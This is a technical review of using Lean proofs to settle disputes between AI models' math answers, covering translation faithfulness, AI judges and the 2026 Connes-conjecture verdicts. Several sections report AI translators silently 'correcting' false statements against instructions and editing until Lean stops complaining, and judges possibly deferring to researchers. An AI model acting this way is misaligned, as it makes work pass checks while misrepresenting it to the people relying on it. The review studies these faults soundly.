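In the main comparison, four small solvers each gave eight responses to 630 problems from MATH-500, the AMC and three years of the AIME. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated the questions. Lin and colleagues allowed eight prover calls per problem, whether the prover took the candidates separately or together. The table gives the results, in percent, for the 1.7-billion-parameter provers. "Proof" counts a problem as solved only if Lean accepted the right answer. "Proof or vote" uses the majority vote when Lean accepted no answer.

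| Solver | Vote alone | Proof, separate | Proof, joint | Proof or vote, separate | Proof or vote, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.4 | 38.7 | 41.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9 | 34.6 | 40.5 | 55.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.8 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

Joint proving beat separate proving with every solver, and the 4-billion-parameter provers gave similar results. But the improvement over voting again depended on the solver, from 6.9 points for the weakest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to half a point for the strongest. Lin and colleagues explain that the problems these provers can solve are mostly ones that Qwen3.5-9B already answers consistently. On the AIME problems, where a check on the vote would be more valuable, no combination of solver and prover produced a proof of the right answer for more than 10% of any year's set.

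Some of the gain for Qwen3.5-0.8B may have come from answers the prover itself proposed. On a third of the problems, all eight of that solver's responses were wrong, so voting among them could not have selected a correct answer.

The proofs the prover found were quite reliable. Only 0.7% to 1.2% of the values Lean accepted were wrong. This isn't directly comparable with BASE's 7%, which is the share of wrong answers that received a proof, but the low error rate is probably due largely to a better translation model than the 7-billion-parameter one BASE used.

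The clearest benefit of joint proving is that it takes less computation. It matched the final accuracy of separate proving with 16,400 tokens (words or parts of words) of prover output per problem instead of 104,700, and Lean's checking took 45% as long.

### Using Lean to train the model that answers

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use Lean earlier, while a model is being trained to solve problems. Reinforcement learning usually needs an answer key. Some researchers have instead rewarded a model for giving its own most common answer, but this can reinforce a mistake the model makes often.

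In JURY-RL, the model attempts each problem eight times, and only its most common answer is checked. An automated pipeline translates that answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts that gave the answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0; otherwise, JURY-RL withholds that reward. This requires only one verification per problem, but it never checks a correct answer that is in the minority. FANS can find a proof for such an answer.

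A missing proof creates a problem for training. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the popular mistakes, and giving every attempt the same reward would teach the model nothing, because the training method learns from differences within the group. Chen and colleagues use a rule they call ResZero:

```
majority attempt:  -c·α + c·α²
other attempt:      α·(z - z̄) + c·α²
```

Here α is the majority's share of the attempts, and c is a constant set to 0.01. For an attempt outside the majority, z is the share of the other minority attempts that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z over the minority attempts.

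For example, suppose five attempts answer A, two answer B and one answers C, and Lean accepts no proof of A. Then α is 5/8. Each B attempt has z = 1/2, since one of the other two minority attempts agrees with it, and the C attempt has z = 0. These three z values average 1/3. The rewards are about +0.108 for each B, −0.204 for C and −0.002 for each A, and they add up to zero.

Chen and colleagues describe the rule as a penalty on the unproved majority, but with c at 0.01 the penalty is tiny. The rule mostly favors the runner-up over answers that very few attempts gave. If all eight attempts agree and Lean accepts no proof, every reward is zero.

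They trained three small models on 7,500 competition problems and tested them on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. The table gives average scores in percent. The methods in the four middle rows use Lean and differ only in what they do when Lean accepts no proof.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, without Lean | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
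| Lean, otherwise reward the majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Lean, otherwise reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Lean, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Models trained with ResZero did about as well as models trained with the answer key, and better than those trained on majority answers or another language model's verdicts, which averaged 34.0%, 30.9% and 41.6%. The differences are small for Llama.

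Rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof search gave a worse average than using no Lean, and afterward neither Qwen model solved any of the 2024 AIME problems. Chen and colleagues think this reward strengthened false agreement among the attempts. Whatever the cause, falling back on the majority after a failed proof is a poor choice during training, although systems that only select answers do it routinely. In those systems the mistake affects one problem, but a model in training may carry it into later ones.

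The Lean pipeline made errors. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. But it accepted only 88.0% of the right answers, compared with 96.1% for the language model. Chen and colleagues blame the errors on translation and the other steps before the proof. Training can tolerate some wrong rewards because it averages over thousands of problems, but someone who needs to settle one dispute can't average out an error.

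### What a single proof is worth

Feng and Shi's figures allow a rough estimate of how far to trust a proof when two models disagree. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is right, and that there was no reason beforehand to prefer either. Suppose also that the prover proves a right answer 31% of the time and a wrong one 7% of the time, and that its success with one answer has no bearing on its success with the other. There are four possible outcomes:

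| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the right answer only | 0.31 × 0.93 | 28.8% |
| Proof of the wrong answer only | 0.69 × 0.07 | 4.8% |
| Proofs of both | 0.31 × 0.07 | 2.2% |
| Proof of neither | 0.69 × 0.93 | 64.2% |

The prover proves exactly one answer in about a third of disputes, and that answer is right about 86% of the time (28.8 / (28.8 + 4.8)). It finds no proof of either answer in nearly two thirds of disputes.

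The two proof attempts probably aren't independent, because both answers go into the same template. If the template contains contradictory assumptions, both answers are provable. If the translation model misread the question in the same way as the model that gave the wrong answer, the wrong answer may be provable and the right one not. Even without independence, a lone proof is right at least 82% of the time if the overall rates of proving right and wrong answers stay at 31% and 7%. The worst case is that the prover never proves both answers, so a lone proof is right in 31 cases out of 38. If every proof of a wrong answer comes with a proof of the right one, a lone proof is always right.

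The rates themselves matter more. The 31% comes from MATH-500, while the 7% is an average over several benchmarks. Replacing the 31% with the 14.5% that Feng and Shi measured on the AMC lowers the 86% to 69%. If the 31% is kept but the rate for wrong answers is 14%, the top of their range, the result is 73%, and if that rate is 1%, the result is 98%. The difficulty of the question therefore has a large effect, because the prover proves fewer right answers to hard questions, and wrong answers make up more of what it proves.

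The figures also come from small provers that had one attempt at each statement. A stronger prover or more attempts would yield more proofs of right answers and leave fewer disputes without a verdict. Either could also yield more proofs of wrong answers that a bad translation makes provable. If the kernel is sound, only a better translation can prevent those proofs.

The assumption of equal odds often fails too, since a vote or a model's track record may already favor one answer. With these rates, a lone proof multiplies the odds of its answer by about six. If earlier evidence made the other answer nine times as likely, the answer with the proof would still have only a 40% chance of being right. A correct proof of a faithful statement would outweigh any vote, but this calculation is for someone who hasn't read the statement and doesn't know whether it is faithful.

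*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in practice. The researchers sampled repeated solutions to the MATH-500 problems, grouped them by answer and looked for Lean proofs. The most popular answer with a proof was right 96% of the time when most of a problem's solutions gave an answer that had a proof, but only 20% of the time when few did. A proof of an unpopular answer therefore more often meant that the translation into Lean was bad than that the majority was wrong. In a manual check, only about 43% of the proofs were of faithfully translated statements.

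Using Lean made overall accuracy slightly worse. Voting alone was right 91.0% of the time, while choosing an answer with a proof where there was one, and voting otherwise, was right 89.1% of the time. Bourigault and colleagues also tried answering only when the vote was confident, without using Lean. This method answered 89% of the problems, and 96.9% of those answers were right.

Bourigault and colleagues' own method, CovCal, accepts an answer with a proof only if enough of the solutions produced well-formed statements, enough have an answer with a proof, and the chosen answer is sufficiently more popular than any rival without a proof. Otherwise it gives no verdict. They set the thresholds on problems with known answers, so that a statistical test can guarantee an error rate below a chosen limit. With a 7-billion-parameter translation model, the stricter of their two tests could not guarantee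 this in any of 20 random splits of the data. With a translation model specialized for proving, it succeeded in 17 of the 20, and CovCal accepted about 48% of the answers, of which 98% were right.

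## How often translations are wrong and how the errors are caught

When Bourigault and colleagues checked accepted proofs from one benchmark by hand, only about 43% were of statements that faithfully translated the original problem. Other researchers have measured translation success rates from 10% to 83%, depending on the translator, the difficulty of the questions and the judge.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested AI translations of 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded each translation that type-checked, and it counted as faithful only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani et al., 2026) used 300 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and 175 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A translation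 passed only if the judge, Gemma4-31B, approved it four times out of four. In *From 67% to 97%* (2026), igorrivin ran Harmonic's Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic collection by Pólya and Szegő, but didn't name the judge and was promoting a competing product.

| Translator | Questions | Judge | Passed Lean | Passed and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 227 textbook statements | GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro | 23.8% | 19.8% |
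| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | same | same | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | same | GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | same | GPT-5.2 | 96.0% | 83.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | 300 from Omni-MATH | Gemma4-31B | 74.0% | 26.7% |
| Sage, using Qwen3.6-27B | same | same | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | 175 from the IMO | same | 48.0% | 10.3% |
| Sage, using Qwen3.6-27B | same | same | 83.4% | 60.0% |
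| Aristotle | 823 from Pólya–Szegő | not named | 97.6% | 67.3% |

Aristotle's 97.6% is the share of problems for which it produced a complete proof, and an accepted proof is little evidence that the formal statement is faithful to the original problem. One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way, using both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out the claim that there is only one.

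### Why type-checking overstates faithfulness

A translation can type-check and still be false. One of the textbook statements says that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the products and inverses of its members. The statement is meant for invertible matrices, but the GPT-5.2 agent left that requirement out of its translation. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

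The type-check rate overstates accuracy even more when the translator can see Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that type-checked, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With only error messages, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the accepted share of those that type-checked fell from 83% to 63%. The model keeps editing until the errors stop, and those edits can drop part of the original meaning.

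Zhang and colleagues found that taking many steps was a useful warning sign that the agent's translation was wrong. When the agent had error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations it finished in one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, so the extra steps may not be what caused the errors.

GPT-5.2 no longer shows what the best models can do. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better without tools, and their score of 83% is probably too low. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations the judge had rejected and found translation errors in only 4. They attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, faulty textbook statements, or both. However, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations the judge had accepted. The textbooks are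 also on GitHub, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the best models of late 2026 seem to translate most undergraduate mathematics correctly.

### Proving two incompatible answers

Two provable answers to a question that has only one give away an unfaithful template, as in the earlier problem about sharing candies. Suppose that one model says 3 children can share 12 candies if each gets 4, and another says 6. Here is a faithful template, followed by a simplified version of the one the AI translator wrote:

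```
12 = ANSWER * 4      -- only 3 works
ANSWER ∣ 12          -- "ANSWER divides 12"
```

Without the 4, Lean accepts 6 as well as 3, because 12 = 6 × 2. It would also accept 1, 2, 4 and 12, but not 5. If the prover had tried 6 first and stopped there, the dispute would have been settled in favor of the wrong answer. Trying both answers exposes the fault without a judge or a reference translation. The disputing models have already supplied both answers, so the test needs only one more proof search.

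Lin and colleagues ran this test on 626 problems from MATH-500, the AMC and the AIME, using their own two small provers. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the templates, the provers found two provable answers for 11 problems (1.8%). The researchers also tested three publicly downloadable translators, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, StepFun-Formalizer-7B and Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B. Across all runs, they caught 225 of these translators' templates (6.1%).

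The true error rates must be higher. An unfaithful template can have exactly one provable answer, like the one that counts 0 as a natural number when the question meant to exclude it. The prover may also fail to find the second proof. In the main run with the downloadable translators, the provers proved an answer for only 46% of the templates, so they could not have caught errors in the rest. That run caught errors in 5.4% of the templates, and further runs with the same templates raised the total to 6.1%. A stronger prover would presumably catch more.

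Even these incomplete counts show a high error rate on hard questions. On MATH-500, the provers proved at least one answer for 50.8% of the templates and two different answers for 4.7%, so about one in eleven of the templates with a proof was certainly wrong. On the 2025 AIME, the figures were 20.3% and 12.2%, so three in five of the templates with a proof were wrong. The researchers had trained the provers to look for second answers and gave them seven wrong answers to try for each problem. A user who accepted the first proof would have missed all of these errors.

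### Looking for contradictory hypotheses

A prover can also test a template without candidate answers by trying to derive `False` from its hypotheses, as Zhou and colleagues did in Isabelle.

Many of the faulty templates that Lin and colleagues examined by hand had hypotheses that contradict each other. One came from a question about a function f on the positive integers. For every n, multiplying each divisor d of n by f(n/d) and adding the results gives 1. The question asks for f(2023), which is 96. The translator declared the values of f to be natural numbers. But n = 1 gives f(1) = 1, and n = 2 gives f(2) + 2f(1) = 1, so f(2) is −1. No function meets the template's conditions, so Lean accepted both 0 and 1 as the answer.

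This check would not catch the candies error, because "ANSWER divides 12" contains no contradiction. It would also miss the error in a template meant to find the quotient when x⁶ − 3 is divided by x + 1 but that allows any polynomial as the remainder. Every proposed quotient then satisfies the equation with some remainder.

Contradictory hypotheses aren't always a mistake. For example, a theorem that no fraction has a square of 2 may assume that such a fraction exists and conclude `False`. If two models disagree about whether something exists, the correct answer may be that the hypotheses contradict each other.

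### Altering the question

Another way to test a translation is to change the original question so that the old answer becomes wrong, translate it again, and see whether the old answer is still provable. If each child gets 2 candies instead of 4, the answer changes from 3 to 6. If the translator again writes "ANSWER divides 12", a prover can still prove 3, which shows that the template leaves out the number of candies per child.

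Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *FaithformBench* to test translators on false claims. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had judged error-free and had GPT-5.2 make each step false. Eight AI systems translated both versions, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or refute the translations. If the translation of a false step is provable, the translator has fixed the mistake without reporting it, which the researchers call silent correction.

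In one case, the altered step assumed that 3^x = 5, and its conclusion had 51 where the original had 45. The translator, Kimina, made x a real number when it translated the original step but a natural number when it translated the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable.

All four translators trained specifically for this work often corrected errors silently. Goedel handled correct steps best and also made the most silent corrections on the three harder problem sets. The four general-purpose models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, made far fewer. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training translators to produce provable statements teaches them to repair false ones.

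When answers conflict, at least one is false, so a translator that is good only at true claims may not be reliable enough to settle the dispute. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged that it had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high. The system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but it corrected some incorrect steps because Lean rejected them as written.

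Models that translate whole proofs have the same fault. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a number or symbol in a theorem or its proof, or deleted the reason for a step. If someone changes 2x = 14 to 2x = 16 in a proof, for example, a faithful translation should contain 2x = 16. The seven models they tested mostly failed to follow such changes and often restored the original. If one model disputes the step 2x = 16 in another's proof, that step could therefore be missing from the Lean version.

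Altering the question catches only translation errors that change whether a statement is true. A useless translator that turned every true claim into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The test also detects a silent correction only if the prover finds a proof, so the measured rate of silent correction is another lower bound.

### Translating back into prose

A model that hasn't seen the original question can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, so that people who can't read Lean can compare the translation with the question. In the candy problem, the translation would be something like "the answer divides 12", and most readers would notice that the 4 was missing.

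The method works less well when the error comes from one of Lean's conventions. A model might render `n ^ (3 / 2)` as "n to the power three halves", which is what Tao's project needed but not what Lean computes. It might also guess the intended theorem from its name in the file. Hirtz and colleagues think translating the code back into prose loses information, so their AI judge compares the question with the Lean code directly.

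### AI judges

Zhang and colleagues compared their two judges with three human reviewers on 59 of Aristotle's translations. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54. Their acceptances were more reliable than their rejections. The human majority confirmed 44 of 46 acceptances but only 10 of 13 rejections.

If a judge's error rate stays fixed, its rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% are correct, because nearly all the translations are faithful. This fits the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 gave two essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2, and in nine other cases Lean proved that translations with different grades were equivalent.

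A judge is more useful if it can point to the error. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match each part of a mathematical text with the corresponding Lean code and mark the parts that disagreed. The best model at locating errors, GPT-6 Astra, found every error in only 34.3% of the 296 faulty translations. Finding every error is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, however, and a single error is enough to reject a translation.

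The researchers also removed the surrounding text from some items, so that nobody could tell what the statement meant. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of these items as impossible to judge. This is a serious weakness for settling disputes, since two models may disagree because the question is ambiguous.

AI judges can also miss errors that a proof exposes. Lin and colleagues gave their 225 faulty templates to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both judges recognized 187 as unfaithful but passed 17 as faithful. When the researchers said that Lean had accepted two answers and asked for an explanation, both judges changed all 17 verdicts. The new verdicts were right, though the judges may have been deferring to the researchers.

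### Proving two translations equivalent

Someone who has two independent translations of a question can use a prover to try to show that each implies the other. If the prover succeeds, the two are logically equivalent, even if they look quite different.

Any two true statements imply each other. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" implies "there are infinitely many primes", because you can prove the second statement without using the first. A proof that two translations are equivalent is therefore informative only if it uses each one to prove the other. Zhang and colleagues required every proof to use the statement it started from. Hirtz and colleagues had a language model look for proofs that didn't.

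With this precaution, Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted. Lean confirmed that 113 pairs were equivalent, including 67 in which the two translations were written differently. The prover reached no result on the other 70. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that two translations differ in meaning, so people would still have to compare those pairs.

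Hirtz and colleagues compared 91 of Sage's translations of IMO problems with versions that people had written. They proved 70 pairs equivalent. In eight cases the human version had a defect or an unfinished part, and in one case Sage had made a mistake. Eleven comparisons were unresolved, and the language model rejected one proof because it didn't use the statement it was supposed to use. So the test can find errors in human translations too, but not an error that both translations share. For example, if both translators think the candies question asks for a divisor of 12, their templates will be equivalent but wrong.

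### Human reading

All these tests depend at some point on a person who knows what the question meant, but people misread formal statements too. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers scored the faulty translation about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On Aristotle's translations, any two reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. The majority also approved two of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol later found errors in them, which Lean confirmed. In one, the agent had dropped the condition a ≤ b, which made the statement false.

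Errors can remain in experts' translations for years. ProofNet, an expert-curated collection of formal statements, includes a theorem from a linear algebra textbook. The book specifies early on that its vector spaces may be over the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet's version covers only the complex numbers, and other experts corrected it in 2026. Feng and colleagues point out that the theorem itself does not specify which numbers it allows. A reader who compared only the theorem with the code would have had no reason to suspect an error.

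### Who should translate when models disagree?

Letting one of the two models translate the question is risky because it can choose the reading that makes its own answer correct. Lin and colleagues tested a small part of this risk. They had each of the three downloadable translators translate every problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The larger prover found two provable answers for 5.0% of the templates made from correct answers and 4.5% of those made from wrong ones. So a wrong answer doesn't seem to make the template less precise. But a template that makes only the wrong answer provable would pass this test, and a biased translator would be most likely to write that kind.

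A third model starts without an answer, but it may add its own guess to the translation. When Hirtz and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B the Omni-MATH questions without their answers, it put a guess into more than 70% of the formal statements. Telling it not to solve the problem lowered this only to 63%. Among the statements that type-checked, nearly half of the guesses were wrong.

Sage reduced the guessing to 2.7% by splitting the work among several agents and mostly writing statements of the form "there is an x such that…". Such a statement is a fair translation of the question, but its proof needn't say what x is, so it might not decide between 3 and 4. For settling a dispute, it is better to fill the answer slot with one of the candidate answers.

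The best arrangement is probably for both sides to agree on the statement before anyone looks for a proof. Once there is a proof, the loser has a reason to find fault with the translation, and the winner has a reason to defend it. Each model could translate the question separately and a prover could then compare the templates. In the earlier dispute over how many natural numbers have a square below 10, the comparison would be:

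```
∀ a : ℕ, {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 < 10}.ncard = a ↔
         {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ n ^ 2 < 10}.ncard = a
```

This is the claim that the two templates accept the same answers. It is false because 4 is right for the first and wrong for the second, so a prover can refute it. Both sides then learn that they disagree about 0 before either has won, and they can ask the person who posed the question. Once they agree on a statement, comparator can check that the prover hasn't changed it.

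The experiments above support only parts of this argument. They show that provers can often establish that two translations are equivalent, and that translators tend to repair false claims. None of them had two disputing models negotiate a statement. Two models with similar training might also agree on a misreading, so someone who understands the question should still read the result.

### Buzzard's questions and OpenAI's October release

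People often meet a formal proof only after someone else has translated the question and published the code. In his November post on Xena, Buzzard gives four questions to ask before believing that such code shows a theorem is true:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

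OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290 (roughly 13%), the code leaves out the main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said the theorem was included. These papers immediately fail the test of whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

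In the "ComparatorChallenges" folder, the file for the paper on Lech's conjecture states only a corollary. Comparator can confirm that a proof matches the statement in such a file, but not that the statement is the paper's main theorem. For the other 250 or so results, someone still has to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper.

Compiling the code can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory trying to compile the 13 million lines. He said he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most of the OpenAI files are presumably much smaller, but anyone relying on one should still compile it.

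Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but the list needs some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a short theorem about even numbers whose axiom list gained the axiom of choice when Lean went from version 4.35.0 to 4.36.0. Nobody had changed the theorem or its proof, but Lean had started using a different library proof for one step. The change was harmless because the axiom of choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms, but a reader comparing the two lists might have suspected tampering. Readers can answer the question about a second kernel with Lean's recheck command, which de Moura notes runs inside a sandbox.

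Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages against all four questions. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them. This is a small sample from one website, but the most common problem, overstated claims, could be found only by comparing the files with the text.

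Nobody has systematically checked OpenAI's papers against the four questions. Buzzard writes that he has no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail, and that nothing prevents people from running them. The release has also made some experts worry about what comes next. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) respond to calls to formalize the whole subject as quickly as possible. They like the idea of a large, coordinated effort but warn that a badly run one would probably do "lasting damage".

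## Two disputed verdicts of 2026: Connes rigidity and Navier–Stokes

In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Lean accepted formal proofs of both, but critics objected. J. L. Nielsen argued that the Connes conjecture was still open. If he is right, OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't answer the question mathematicians had asked. Bastounis and colleagues accepted the Navier–Stokes theorem but objected that Lean had never checked the proof in OpenAI's paper. Even if they are right, the Lean proof still answers the Navier–Stokes question mathematicians had asked.

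### Recovering a group from its algebra

A group is a set of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that you can carry out one after another. Each element of a group G corresponds to a matrix, usually infinite, that shuffles a list of all the elements of G. These matrices, their combinations and certain limits of those combinations make up the group von Neumann algebra, L(G). Connes's conjecture is about when L(G) determines G.

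Different groups often have the same algebra. For example, the two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if you add them with carrying, dropping anything carried out of the left digit, and another if you add each digit separately without carrying. The groups differ because every number added to itself gives 00 in the second but not in the first, where 01 + 01 is 10. The algebra of both amounts to lists of four complex numbers that you add and multiply entry by entry.

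The conjecture covers only groups with two properties that rule out such easy examples. One is that the group is ICC ("infinite conjugacy classes"), meaning that it is infinite and that for every element g except the identity, the products hgh⁻¹ take infinitely many values as h runs through the group.

It must also have Kazhdan's property (T). Suppose a group acts on a space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one, by transformations that preserve lengths and angles. The group has property (T) if you can choose a finite set of its elements and a positive threshold so that the following holds for every such action. If the chosen elements all move some vector of length 1 by less than the threshold, then the whole group leaves some nonzero vector fixed. The whole numbers under addition don't have this property. Suppose each number n rotates the plane by n times a tiny angle. For any finite set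 and threshold, if the angle is small enough, the chosen numbers move every vector of length 1 by less than the threshold, yet the whole group leaves no nonzero vector fixed.

Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that if an ICC group with property (T) has the same algebra as another group, the two groups are isomorphic, that is, they differ only in the names of their elements. Shuoxing Zhou writes in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) that experts came to think this was too broad. Cyril Houdayer has since proposed a narrower version for a more geometric class of groups, the higher-rank lattices. None of the counterexamples of 2026 settles that version, so someone who asks two models whether "Connes's rigidity conjecture" is true may get two different answers that are both correct.

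### OpenAI's infinite family

OpenAI announced its counterexample on 1 August as one of ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, explains that the counterexample is an infinite list of groups. All of them are ICC, have property (T) and have the same algebra, but no two are isomorphic. A single pair would have refuted the conjecture, but the infinite list also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra.

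The construction resembles the binary example. OpenAI combines a fixed group H with a commutative group D on which H acts. In one version of D, every element added to itself gives 0, while in the other, some elements give 0 only when you add four copies. Fourier analysis replaces D with a probability space on which H acts, and the algebra of the combined group depends only on that action. The two versions of D lead to matching actions, so the algebras are the same. No element of H except the identity ever returns to the identity when you repeat it, so any element that takes exactly four repetitions to return must come from D. Only one of the combined groups has such elements, so the two aren't isomorphic. Shifted versions of the construction give the rest of the list.

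### Nielsen's objections

Nielsen posted a reply on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers. The Mathstodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its abstract on 13 September. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and claimed to have found "two independent paths to failure", either of which would invalidate the result. One concerns the definition of property (T). Nielsen formalized both obstructions in Lean, without any `sorry`, and concluded that "the conjecture remains open".

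Both sides therefore had Lean code that compiled. Unless a kernel bug or an added axiom explains this, they must have proved different statements, and the dispute is about which statement is relevant to Connes's conjecture.

If Lean has accepted a proof that certain groups exist, a critic can't refute the formal theorem by finding a bad step in the construction. The critic has to show that a definition in the theorem, such as that of an ICC group, property (T) or the algebra, means something other than its name suggests.

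The definition of property (T) is a sensible place to look for an error. If OpenAI's definition were too weak, it might admit groups that don't have property (T), and the conjecture makes no claim about those. If it were too strong, every group that met it would still have property (T), and the counterexample would stand. One test for a definition that is too weak is to try to prove in Lean that the integers under addition satisfy it, since they don't have property (T). A more thorough test is to prove that OpenAI's definition is equivalent to a standard one.

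An unfamiliar definition of property (T) may still be correct, because mathematicians define the property in several equivalent ways. The definition above requires one finite set and one threshold for all actions. Another lets the set and threshold depend on the action. Exactly the same groups satisfy both definitions, even though the second looks weaker.

No specialist appears to have publicly upheld either of Nielsen's objections, though nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal. MathWorld lists the conjecture as disproved. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results, but only one covered the Connes chapter. That assessment judged the main construction sound and raised mostly minor points about notation and exposition. This is thin evidence, and the audit doesn't discuss Nielsen. It is dated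 three days before theHigherGeometer's post.

The audit also shows how a careful critic can go wrong. In another chapter, on quantum information, a reviewer objected that a lemma used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The reviewer had worked from text extracted from the PDF, and the software had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed failure to success. The reviewer withdrew the objection, which was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the manuscript. Critics can misread a statement just as translators can, so it makes sense to check an objection against the original before giving it weight.

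### Two more counterexamples

Even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's code, the conjecture would not be open, because there are other counterexamples. Zhou had a preliminary proof by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance. Zhou keeps both D and H and changes only how H acts on D, whereas OpenAI changes the commutative group D.

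Zhou used Lean to check selected parts of the argument. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, also lists a conditional formalization, which assumes some results without proving them. So Zhou's counterexample has had less formal checking than OpenAI's. But the written proof uses property (T) as specialists understand it and doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition. Zhou cites a theorem by Yehuda Shalom to show that one of the groups has property (T). Zhou also thanks Shalom and Houdayer for comments, which suggests that both experts saw the paper, but they may not have checked every step.

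Anthropic has published a third counterexample in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, whose main proof ends on its tenth page. The first group consists of pairs (n, g). Here n is a list of four whole numbers and g is a 4 × 4 matrix of whole numbers from a standard family, the symplectic matrices. The rule for multiplying two pairs is:

```
(n, g) · (m, h) = (n + g m, g h)
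```

The second group uses the same rule but consists of the pairs (n + ½W(g), g), where W(g) is a list of four whole numbers calculated from g, so some of the pairs contain halves. The formula for W ensures that multiplying two such pairs always gives another pair of this form.

In the first group, the pairs (0, g), one for each matrix g, multiply the same way the matrices do. In the second group, no choice of one pair per matrix has this property, and the proof shows that this prevents the two groups from being isomorphic. Their algebras are still the same. The halves in the second group act as square roots of certain elements, and both algebras contain suitable square roots whether or not these come from the group.

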